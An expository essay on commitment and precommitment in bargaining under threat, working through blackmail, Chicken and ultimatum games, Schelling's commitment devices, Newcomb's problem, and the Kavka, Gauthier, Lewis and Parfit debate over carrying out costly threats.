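# Commitment and Precommitment in Bargaining under Threat

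## Threats, commitments and the games used to study them

Two parties who would both gain from an agreement can still fight over its terms, and either may try to win by giving up the freedom to back down. A government that has sworn never to pay for hostages, for example, leaves the kidnapper to decide whether kidnapping is still worthwhile. Economists have studied this tactic since the 1950s, at first in wage talks, house sales and nuclear deterrence. Decision theorists came to it later, through puzzles about what happens when one party can predict the other.

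A commitment here means a fixed disposition to act in a stated way, whether or not doing so is best when the time comes. A precommitment is a commitment made before the situation it governs arises. Odysseus made one when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. *Precommitments* (2026) opens with this story.

### A blackmail game

A blackmailer has photographs that could ruin a woman. He can demand money for them or leave her alone. If he demands money, she can pay or refuse, and if she refuses, the photographs go to the newspapers. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 20. (The units are arbitrary, and he may value the money more than she does.) If she refuses, she loses 100, and he loses 1 for the bother and the risk. If he never makes the demand, both get 0.

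| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | Target would give in | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens | −10, 20 | −100, −1 |
| Blackmailer does not threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means settling the last choice first and then treating it as known when settling the choice before it. Once the demand has arrived, the target compares −10 with −100 and gives in. The blackmailer can work that out beforehand, so he compares 20 with 0 and makes the demand.

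Now suppose the target has bound herself to refuse, and the blackmailer knows it. Making the demand would bring him −1 instead of 20, so he leaves her alone. She ends with 0 instead of the −10 she got when she was free to choose, and she never has to carry out the ruinous refusal. This works only if he is nearly sure she would refuse. If he puts the chance of refusal at *q*, the demand is worth 20(1 − *q*) − *q* to him, or 20 − 21*q*, which is positive until *q* reaches 20/21, about 95%, so he may still make the demand even if he thinks she would probably refuse.

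The blackmailer can also bind himself to make the demand and punish a refusal, no matter what he learns about her. If she is still free to choose, she pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. If she binds herself to refuse anyway, she loses 100. If each makes a binding commitment before learning of the other's, the result is one neither wanted: he releases the photographs, she loses 100 and he loses 1.

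All this assumes that a refusal triggers the harm. If the blackmailer can instead choose, after she refuses, between publishing (−1) and dropping the matter (0), he drops it. She can foresee that, so she refuses and the threat fails. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered the distinctive feature of such a threat to be that its maker would never gain by fulfilling it. He can still gain by committing himself to it in advance, since a threat that works never has to be fulfilled.

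So the threat needs a commitment behind it just as much as the refusal does. A threat, promise or refusal is credible when the other side has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. The credibility required depends on the payoffs, which favour the blackmailer in this game. The target does better to pay if she thinks the chance of publication is above 10%, so his threat needs only 10% credibility, while her refusal needs 95%.

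### Equilibrium, and what it rules out

A player's best reply is the choice that gives that player the best outcome, given what the others do. When every player's plan is a best reply to everyone else's, the plans form a Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for studying these equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it, so the players could not all go on believing it.

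The blackmail game has an equilibrium in which the blackmailer threatens and his target gives in. In another equilibrium, she plans to refuse and he makes no threat. Neither gains by changing plans alone, because he would lose 1 by threatening, and she gets 0 whatever she plans as long as he sends no letter.

Game theorists' standard reason for rejecting the peaceful equilibrium is that it is not subgame perfect. The lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* describe subgame perfection as optimal behaviour from any point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The target would want to pay once she has the letter, so a plan to refuse fails the test. The textbook chapter *Extensive-Form Games* presents the requirement as a way of eliminating threats that a player would never carry out. It eliminates the target's refusal for the same reason that it eliminates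 the blackmailer's empty threat in the version where he chooses last.

Commitment is still possible, but it has to enter the game as an earlier move that removes the tempting option or makes it too unattractive to choose. When such a move is available, binding oneself can be rational by even the strictest standard. These games are easy to analyze when only one player can make such a move, but harder when both can.

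### Chicken and the ultimatum game

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs below come from *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of university lecture notes, where they describe an international crisis in which each side chooses whether to escalate.

| Driver 1's payoff, driver 2's payoff | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives on |
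|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 drives on | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each driver does best to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve otherwise. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver wins and the other swerves. In a third, each drives on with probability one in five, so they crash 4% of the time and each has an expected payoff of −0.2. Slantchev next lets one side move first and destroy its own means of retreat. The opponent must then choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −5, so it swerves, and the side that committed itself gets 1.

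Shared expectations can also settle such a game. Myerson describes a similar one in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. With no shared idea of whose it is, in the symmetric equilibrium each claims it 99% of the time and gains nothing on average. If both understand that the asset belongs to one of them, the other defers, and neither has to commit in advance. The payoffs alone don't determine which of them should be seen as the owner.

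In the ultimatum game, a proposer names a division of 10, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. With only two possible proposals, the game looks like this.

| Proposer's payoff, responder's payoff | Responder would accept either | Responder would accept only an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer demands 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer demands 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

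The responder would rather accept 1 than get 0, so by backward induction the proposer demands 9. A responder who has visibly committed herself to rejecting anything under half gets 5. The best replies follow the same pattern as in the blackmail table, with the proposer as the blackmailer and the responder as the target.

Yet most people would hesitate to call the proposer a blackmailer, because of the difference in the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. In the ultimatum game it is 0 for both, which is what they had before they met, so a responder who turns down 1 has passed up a gain. The blackmailer has lowered the target's disagreement point from 0 to −100 and then demands payment to restore it.

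### Threats, promises, offers and demands

A threat is a conditional commitment to harm the other side unless it complies, where carrying out the threat also hurts the one who made it. This excludes some of what people ordinarily call threats. A country that would want to fight back if attacked is only informing its neighbours of its incentives when it announces that it will fight, and Schelling treats the announcement as mere communication.

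A promise is a commitment to benefit the other side if it complies. Slantchev points out that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but only if the prisoner can bind himself not to inform. Both would gain from that promise, but they may find no way to make it binding.

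An offer proposes an exchange and leaves the other side where it was if it refuses. A demand for a share of the gains from trade is an offer whose maker insists on a particular price. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the owner would sell it for as little as $16,000. A sale creates $4,000 of gain, and both sides prefer any price in between to no sale. A buyer who insists on $16,000 takes nothing from the owner by walking away. But his threat to walk away has the same credibility problem as a blackmailer's threat, because he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house, and the owner may know it. Commitment therefore helps both hard bargainers and extortionists. Telling them apart depends on the baseline outcome used to judge whether an act is harmful, and the two sides may well dispute that baseline.

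### Agents that adjust and agents that don't

The outcome of all these games depends on who adjusts to whom. A responsive agent picks the best reply to whatever it learns the other side will do. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls such agents "consequentialists" and describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but they also give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

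An unconditional agent acts the same way whatever the other side does and whatever anyone expects it to do. Examples are a target who refuses every demand and a blackmailer who threatens everybody, including people he knows will refuse.

When a responsive agent meets an unconditional one, the responsive agent does all the adjusting. Two responsive agents face what Schelling describes as a regress: I concede because I think he won't, and he won't because he thinks I will. Each would retreat if necessary and knows that the other would too, and there is no obvious place to stop. If two unconditional agents make incompatible demands, neither gives way and they end up in conflict.

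### Newcomb's problem

An unconditional refusal protects the target only if the blackmailer predicts it, because he decides whether to write before she has refused anything. The standard puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

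Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The player can no longer change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a follower of CDT takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Expected winnings are $990,000 for a player who takes only the closed box and $11,000 for one who takes both, so a follower of EDT takes only the closed box.

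Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate, in advance, a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box is irrational. The blackmail target is in a similar position before the letter arrives. Once she has it, followers of both CDT and EDT would pay, because paying then has better effects and is also better news.

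### First in time and first in logic

Ordinary people can predict one another's decisions. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares (2014) recalls having to persuade half a dozen team leads at Google to sign off on a project. He met each of them in person and varied his pitch slightly according to which parts he expected to appeal to that person. Although each pitch came before the team lead's decision, it depended on that decision through Soares's forecast, so a team lead who cared about different things would have heard a different pitch.

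One decision is logically prior to a second when somebody works out the second from a prediction of the first, whichever happens earlier in time. Demski (2018), in *Logical Time*, gives an example from chess. A player imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one ended. Demski offers this as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously.

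Correlation alone doesn't give one decision this kind of priority. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a predictor and an agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and we could infer nothing about one from a change in the other's colour. A causal decision theorist can accept the example and still resist the conclusion. On that view, Soares's pitch and the team leads' decisions both depended on what the team leads were already like, and no decision affected an earlier pitch.

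In the blackmail game, the blackmailer may decide whether to write by predicting whether the target would refuse. Her refusal is then logically prior to his demand, even though it comes later. But she may also be able to predict him. If she decides whether to refuse by predicting whether he would go ahead regardless, his commitment to going ahead is prior to her refusal. Schelling imagined a simpler world, in which anyone can make an offer absolutely binding by adding the words "cross my heart". When people bargain face to face in that world, the first firm offer wins. When they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before reading the other's, which leaves them stuck. If each side can predict the other's letter before it is written, the order in which the letters were sent no longer settles whose commitment shapes the other's.

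## Binding oneself by outside means

A buyer who announces that he won't go above a certain price is committed only if something would punish him for going back on his word or stop him from doing so. This is Schelling's own account of commitment, and it involves no predictors. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he got the idea as a graduate student from reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

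The enforcement can come from a court, an employer, an angry union membership or a slow postal service. The other side has to see the enforcement, and the person it binds must have no easy way to undo it.

### The house and the bet

In the earlier example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell it for $16,000. The buyer wants the owner to believe that he will pay $16,000 at most. He could make this true by moving his business out of the neighbourhood, so that the house lost its appeal, but then he would gain nothing from the low price. Schelling suggests a bet instead. The buyer signs an enforceable agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the agreement to the seller.

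Before the bet, the buyer would have gained $2,000 by paying $18,000 for the house. Now he would lose $3,000, so he would rather not buy it, and the seller can work this out too. At $16,000, the buyer still gains $4,000 because he forfeits nothing.

The forfeit has to be large enough to change the buyer's later choice; otherwise it is simply a loss to him. If it were only $3,000, he would still be $100 ahead at $16,900, so the seller could hold out for that price. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treats commitment in general as a penalty that a player attaches to his own alternatives.

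The seller can get around even the $5,000 bet by bargaining with the third party. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller offers him $100 to release the buyer and warns that he will otherwise sell at that price. The third party does better to take the $100. If the seller then gets $18,000 for the house, he is $1,900 better off than if he had sold it for $16,000.

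Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments just move the negotiation to a third party, who the bargainer hopes will be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. Betting with a large number of people would help, because the seller would have to find and pay all of them. So would betting with a firm that depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Myerson has a more basic objection to relying on contracts, which is that somebody has to enforce them. If the state does, we still need to know what commits its officials to punishing people who break contracts and leaving everyone else alone. On this view, the courts depend on the same kind of commitments they were supposed to explain.

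### Agents, audiences and reputation

A buyer can also send an agent who lacks the authority to pay more. Suppose a company's directors have authorised their agent to offer $16,000, and their rules prevent them from meeting again for several months. The seller can read the authorisation and see that the directors can't change it during the negotiation. A government gets the same advantage when its legislature has fixed the terms and adjourned. Schelling points out that negotiators' power often rests on an obvious inability to make concessions, although negotiators themselves usually recommend full authority and flexibility.

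The device fails if the agent can reach the directors by telephone. It also works badly if the agent's pay depends on reaching an agreement, whatever the terms, because he then has a reason to get round his instructions. But a principal can also benefit from an agent's private motives. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling explains the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money in the same way, because they will carry out threats that their employer might shrink from.

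Public pledges work by making a concession humiliating. In one of Schelling's examples, a union plans to ask for a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. Management now knows that the officials might lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60.

For this to work, the members have to learn both what the union demanded and what it got. Management can therefore try to insist on secret talks, or offer part of the rise as fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. Vague pledges are also hard to check. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, declared that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet set the basic allotments, so nobody could have told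 afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A precise number isn't enough either, because few people would believe that a union was unshakeably committed to $2.07½. A union can more plausibly commit itself to a principle, such as matching the cost of living, that happens to produce that figure.

A negotiator can also bind himself by staking his reputation in other negotiations. A union that bargains with many companies can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others. A company with one plant and one union can't make that argument. When there are only two parties, a negotiator can stake his reputation with his opponent, as long as they will meet again.

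Myerson shows how the prospect of a second game can bind people who care only about their own payoffs. Two players first play a round in which each gets 30 if both are friendly, but either can get 50 by turning aggressive. In the second round they play a different game, which has a good equilibrium worth 50 to each and a bad one worth 20. If both understand that aggression in the first round will lead to the bad equilibrium, a player who turns aggressive gains 20 in the first round but loses 30 in the second. The threat is credible because each player does best to be aggressive once both expect aggression. The arrangement would fail if the second round repeated the first game, because neither player would have a reason to be friendly in the last round, so neither could offer friendliness then as a reward.

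One clear advantage of a reputation over a bet is that nobody can sell the threatener a release from it. The opponent may say he won't think less of a threatener who backs down, but he can't promise this convincingly. However, reputation does little to bind a blackmailer who will never deal with this target again and whose other targets will never hear how the affair ended.

### Being out of reach

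A threat has to reach its target to work. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling extends this reasoning to a law, which he admits may be impractical, that would confine all of a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping took place. More ordinary precautions remove the power to comply. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, and a time lock keeps bank staff from opening the vault before a set time.

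Schelling adds that a person might escape extortion by having his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, and government bans on ransom payments rest on similar reasoning. The secret ballot is perhaps the neatest case. Because secrecy is mandatory, voters cannot prove how they voted, so anyone who threatens them cannot tell whether the threat worked.

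Negotiators can be immune to a threat that falls outside their authority. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, for example, one may threaten a punitive tariff on something else. The threat will fail if the other country's representatives have no authority even to consider other goods.

The target must take these measures, and the threatener must know about them, before he commits himself. A target who leaves town after the threatener has bound himself gains nothing. If he wrongly believes that his message will reach her, he may bind himself to punish her for ignoring a threat she never received, and both lose.

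### Anger and guilt

Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener can likewise claim to want revenge so strongly that he would ignore the consequences for himself, though Schelling thinks this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

The economist Robert Frank built a theory of commitment around emotion. According to Collins's summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt restrains people from cheating when calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when calculation favours letting the matter drop. Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, expressed much the same idea in the title *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses anger and frustration to explain the threatener's power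 to commit, which earlier formal work on Schelling's ideas had taken for granted.

Anger would help the seller. The buyer's bet works if the seller is calm and takes $16,000 because the alternative is no sale, but it fails if the seller would keep the house out of spite. A buyer who knew the seller's temper might not try it. Unlike the bet, anger also involves no third party who could be paid off.

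The device works only if other people can recognise the emotion. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) reports an ultimatum-game experiment in which proposers saw a written threat and a film clip of an angry or neutral face before deciding how much to offer a responder. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When the responder demanded an even split, which was believable anyway, the expression made no difference. So anger seems to make a threat more credible when it would otherwise be doubted. But the offers measure what the proposers believed, and a responder who could fake the expression well enough would have got the same benefit. Real anger also cools, which matters if the threat has to be carried out months later.

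### The kind of commitment extortion needs

The house buyer commits himself to a price, but a blackmailer has to make his commitment depend on whether his target pays. If he is going to publish the photographs whatever happens, the target has no reason to pay. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) distinguishes commitments by what they depend on, and one of its games shows that the difference can matter a great deal.

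| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays left, which is better for him whatever Row does, and Row replies with top. Each gets 2. Column would like Row to play bottom, which would give Column 3.

Committing to an act doesn't help Column. If he binds himself to left, Row still plays top. If he binds himself to right, Row plays bottom and Column gets only 1.

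Column can do a little better by committing to a randomised strategy. If he binds himself to play left three-quarters of the time and right one-quarter, Row expects 1.5 from either top or bottom. If he commits to playing right slightly more often than that, bottom becomes Row's better choice, and Column's expected payoff is about 2.5.

Column gets the full 3 by making his commitment conditional on Row's move. He commits to playing right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom. Column never has to carry out the threat, which would have lowered his payoff by 2.

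Players can also make their commitments conditional on other players' commitments. This adds nothing when two players commit in a fixed order, since the second has only an act left to commit to, but it can matter with three. In another of the paper's games, the player who commits first wants the last player to make a particular move, but the middle player can profit by threatening to punish that move. If the first player can make his commitment conditional only on acts, he gets at most 1. He gets 2 if he can commit to retaliating against the middle player for making the threat, because the middle player then gets 3 by making no threat and at most 1 by making one.

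Harrenstein and colleagues use "extortion" as a technical term for a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available, given those already made. When the commitments are conditional on acts, each player makes one promise and a number of threats. A kidnapper promises to free the hostage if he gets the ransom and threatens to cut off another toe if he doesn't. A blackmailer promises silence if he is paid and threatens to publish if he isn't. The term also covers noncriminal cases, such as a responder in the ultimatum game who makes one promise, to accept half, and several threats, to reject each lower offer.

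They also prove that in a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. Committing first to an act can be a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, where whoever has to commit first loses. The proof assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and that circumstances determine who commits first. They don't explain how that order comes about, although it is the main thing in dispute between two people who both want to be first.

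### How firm a refusal must look

In the blackmail game, the target is safe only if *q*, the blackmailer's estimate of the chance of refusal, is at least 20/21, or about 95%, and few of the devices above are that reliable.

Suppose a blackmailer's target posts a bond that she forfeits to a third party if she ever pays him. Paying costs her 10 and refusing costs her 100, so the forfeit must exceed 90 to make refusing the better choice. With a forfeit of 95, paying would cost her 105, and a blackmailer who believes the bond is binding leaves her alone.

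The blackmailer may doubt that the bond will hold, because once his letter has arrived, everyone involved would like to be rid of it. Without the bond, the target would lose 10 instead of 100, and the blackmailer would get 20 instead of −1. The bondholder gets nothing if the target refuses the demand, so he should accept even a small payment to release her. The demand is worth making if the blackmailer puts the chance of a release that costs him nothing above one in 21. The target therefore needs a bondholder who will almost certainly refuse any offer to release her.

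The blackmailer can make the victim's task harder by threatening a *risk* of publication. Schelling noticed that a threat with a large chance of failing is better kept small, and that a player can scale it down by committing himself to a lottery. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who could hardly threaten a certain crash but can create a moderate risk of one. The driver speeds up until a fatal accident becomes a real danger, and slows down only when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window.

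In the blackmail game, an 11% chance of publication is just enough to make a responsive target pay, and a refusal then lowers the blackmailer's payoff by 0.11 on average instead of 1. The demand is profitable until *q* reaches 20/20.11, about 99.5%. This assumes he can bind himself to the lottery and that she believes him, neither of which is easy.

Increasing a blackmailer's loss from a failed threat helps his target much more than making her refusal slightly firmer. If the police caught enough blackmailers to raise his average loss from 1 to 20, he would not threaten anyone he thought more likely than not to refuse.

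### Cross my heart

Schelling remarked that the world has no simple, universal way for people or nations to make such commitments. Most methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. He invented the "cross my heart" society to see what would happen without these obstacles.

Where everyone treats certain words as binding, a buyer who says them first and names $16,000 gets the house at that price. If the seller says them first and names $19,000, the buyer pays it, since a gain of $1,000 is better than none. If only the members of a cult treat the words as binding, they have an advantage over outsiders, because a member's $16,000 is a final offer while an outsider's $19,000 is still open to bargaining.

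When members bargain by letter, a member benefits from being known to be unreachable, because someone who can't receive the other's letter can't be deterred by it. The other person then knows that only his own restraint can prevent a deadlock. When both can receive letters, each has to consider that the other may already have signed, and the risk may make both hesitate. If neither hesitates, the buyer signs for $16,000, the seller signs for $19,000, and there is no sale. Later formal models give how often each side should commit itself when the other may be doing the same.

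## Keeping a costly resolve without outside means

Suppose the target in the blackmail game can't post a bond or send an agent, and nobody else will ever learn the outcome. All she can do is resolve to refuse. Suppose too that the blackmailer is a good judge of character, so bluffing won't work.

Before a blackmail letter arrives, the target is best off being disposed to refuse, but once she has the letter, she is best off paying. She can work this out in advance, so if she expects to act on the best reasons she has at the time, she expects to pay. It is hard to see how she could then sincerely intend to refuse. The blackmailer sees that she would pay, so he sends the letter.

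For the same reason, a blackmailer who chooses whether to publish only after a refusal can't sincerely intend to publish.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the intended act, because the intention has few other effects. A deterrent intention also affects what the rival does, and in this case that effect outweighs everything else.

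The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't form the intention to retaliate, though a vengeful leader could do so easily. A leader who is disposed to retaliate despite conclusive moral reasons against it either doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive for him, and so isn't good, or does, and so isn't rational. He can grit his teeth and pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts that only as trying to form the intention. A rational intention rests on reasons for the act, and this leader has reasons only for having the intention.

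Kavka's third paradox is therefore that a good leader may have a duty to corrupt himself. He can't do this just by deciding to, so he has to start some process, such as re-education, that he hopes will make him willing to retaliate. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already considered handing retaliation over to zealots or machines, and Kavka adds the option of handing it over to the defender's own future self.

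The leader can try to become vengeful even though bluffing sounds easier, because he can still bluff if he fails. When the disaster is big enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it justifies the attempt.

The blackmail target has fewer moral worries, since a refusal mostly hurts her. She could try to become someone who hates blackmailers more than she fears exposure. That might work if she started early enough, but it would give her new reasons, so it wouldn't show that a person with her present reasons could rationally refuse.

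### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Kavka restated the problem without war or morality, and Somers (2010) quotes his version in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to someone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The winner will have the money hours before the time to drink the toxin and is free to change his mind.

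Somers separates two steps in the reasoning. The first is that nobody would drink, because by then the money is won or lost and drinking adds only pain. The second is that someone who knows he won't drink tomorrow can't intend tonight to do so. Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, yet a rational person apparently can't get the money when he only has to intend to drink.

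Somers thinks people could form the intention to drink the toxin. One person might convince himself that the billionaire is lying and will force him to drink. Another might sign a contract with himself and take enough pride in his word to believe he would keep it. These methods may work, but the first person believes something false, and the second relies on a concern for his word that the puzzle leaves out. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the action it produced is irrational, so the result is useless to a rational player.

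In the toxin puzzle, someone who wins the million by intending to drink the toxin still suffers a day's illness if he follows through. If a target's resolve to refuse threats succeeds, she never has to act on it, so she has even more reason to adopt it. But once a threatening letter has arrived, she is in a worse position than the drinker, who at least has his million.

### Gauthier's case for following through

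In a 1984 paper on deterrence, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to carry out the acts the policy requires, including acts that would otherwise be irrational. He said that someone whose threat has failed should still carry it out because the expected value of her policy "depended on her willingness to stick to her guns" (quoted in Parfit, 2001, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*).

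A later paper, Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), explains the thought behind this with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later, and both would gain by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has had his neighbour's help, returning it would only leave him worse off. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

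Gauthier concludes that the first farmer reasons wrongly. If he wants his life to go well, he should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including what it makes possible. A farmer whose deliberation leads him to honour his assurances can give them sincerely, and so gets the help he needs to harvest his crops. It is therefore rational for him to return the help, even though he would gain at that moment by leaving for Florida.

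On this view a rational person drinks the toxin. Gauthier points out that someone who wanted the million would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth set to release the toxin in the morning, if that would convince the billionaire. Making up his mind to drink would spare him that night. A critic can accept this and still say that only the decision to drink is rational and that drinking is still foolish. Gauthier objects that the critic's rational agent then has to outwit her own rationality, and he thinks a theory that avoids this is better.

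Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and follows it even where he would choose differently if starting afresh. A more cautious planner adopts only plans he expects to want to follow at every stage, and so gives up on refusing blackmail. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz counts McClennen among those who argued, in effect, that being able to bind themselves would save certain kinds of agents from a series of choices that ends in a sure loss.

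### Separate verdicts on the plan and the act

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sides with Kavka. He argues that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Gauthier had called this inconsistent, but Lewis sees no inconsistency in judging different acts differently. He does find it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one if deterrence fails.

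Lewis saw that to implant an intention in herself, a person has to implant something that will move her to fulfil it, presumably a desire. Fulfilling the intention would then serve one of her desires, so it is hard to see why doing so would be irrational. He answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with all the others. For example, a target who had taught herself to loathe blackmailers could satisfy the loathing by refusing, but ruin nearly everything else she cared about.

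Lewis also thought the paradox was good fun for philosophers and had nothing to do with the American nuclear deterrent. It arises only where bluffing won't work, nobody can make retaliation automatic, uncertainty about what might happen isn't frightening enough alone to deter, and retaliating would serve no purpose. Someone who has staked her reputation on a threat doesn't face the paradox, because carrying out the threat protects her reputation.

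Parfit uses a case from Schelling to argue that an act can be irrational even when it was rational to enter the state that produces it. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless and leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts were useful, since they convinced the robber. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows exactly what it does, and the crazy behaviour achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view the behaviour is still rational because it comes from a state worth being in, which is very hard to believe.

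Parfit adds that a deterrent policy needs only the disposition to retaliate, and that the act itself is an unwelcome side effect. This argument works well for the drug, because the robber can observe its presence directly. It is less convincing if the blackmailer learns about the target's disposition by predicting the choice she will make, which is the kind of case functional decision theory starts from.

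### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In Parfit's coconut example, two people on a desert island can read each other's characters. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and he plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. She does, and because he can see this, he has no reason to threaten her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut.

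If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, she should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this. But the same argument applies to the fulfiller. If he reasonably expected a better life from always carrying out his threats, it is rational for him to set off the bomb, even though it kills them both. The argument therefore supports the person who makes a threat as much as the person who resists it.

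This matters for the blackmail target. The table below uses the version of the game in which the blackmailer decides after a refusal whether to publish. Where both players can keep a costly resolve, the table assumes that each adopts one before learning of the other's.

| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | Blackmailer can't keep a costly resolve | Blackmailer can keep a costly resolve |
|---|---|---|
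| Target can't keep a costly resolve | 0, 0 | −10, 20 |
| Target can keep a costly resolve | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |

If nobody could keep a costly resolve, the target would be safe, because the blackmailer's threat would be empty. The target needs resolve only if the blackmailer has it too, enjoys revenge, or has arranged for the photographs to go out automatically. If an argument showed that everyone can rationally keep a costly resolve, the target and the blackmailer would both move from the top left of the table to the bottom right.

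### Gauthier's retreat

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defence of carrying out failed threats. His new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone.

Threats usually fail the test. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farms share a lane, and one farmer threatens to let it go to ruin if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane. He would rather maintain the lane alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. So he can't rationally carry out the threat, and since he knows this, he can't sincerely make it.

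The test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose the first farmer values harvesting alone at 5, while mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth 0. Mutual help averages 6.4, so a firm assurance looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, honouring it would leave him with 0 instead of 5, and under the test he need not do so. His neighbour gets 9 without the arrangement, 10 if he is certain to return her help, and an average of only 8 if he returns it just when he is lucky, so she declines. Gauthier accepts such losses because he thinks no account of reasons can make a person's acts look best from every point in time.

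Gauthier then makes an exception for some threats that are part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one retaliation and still be better off than it would have been without the policy. Such a policy can't include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. He also suggests that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, but he doesn't develop the idea.

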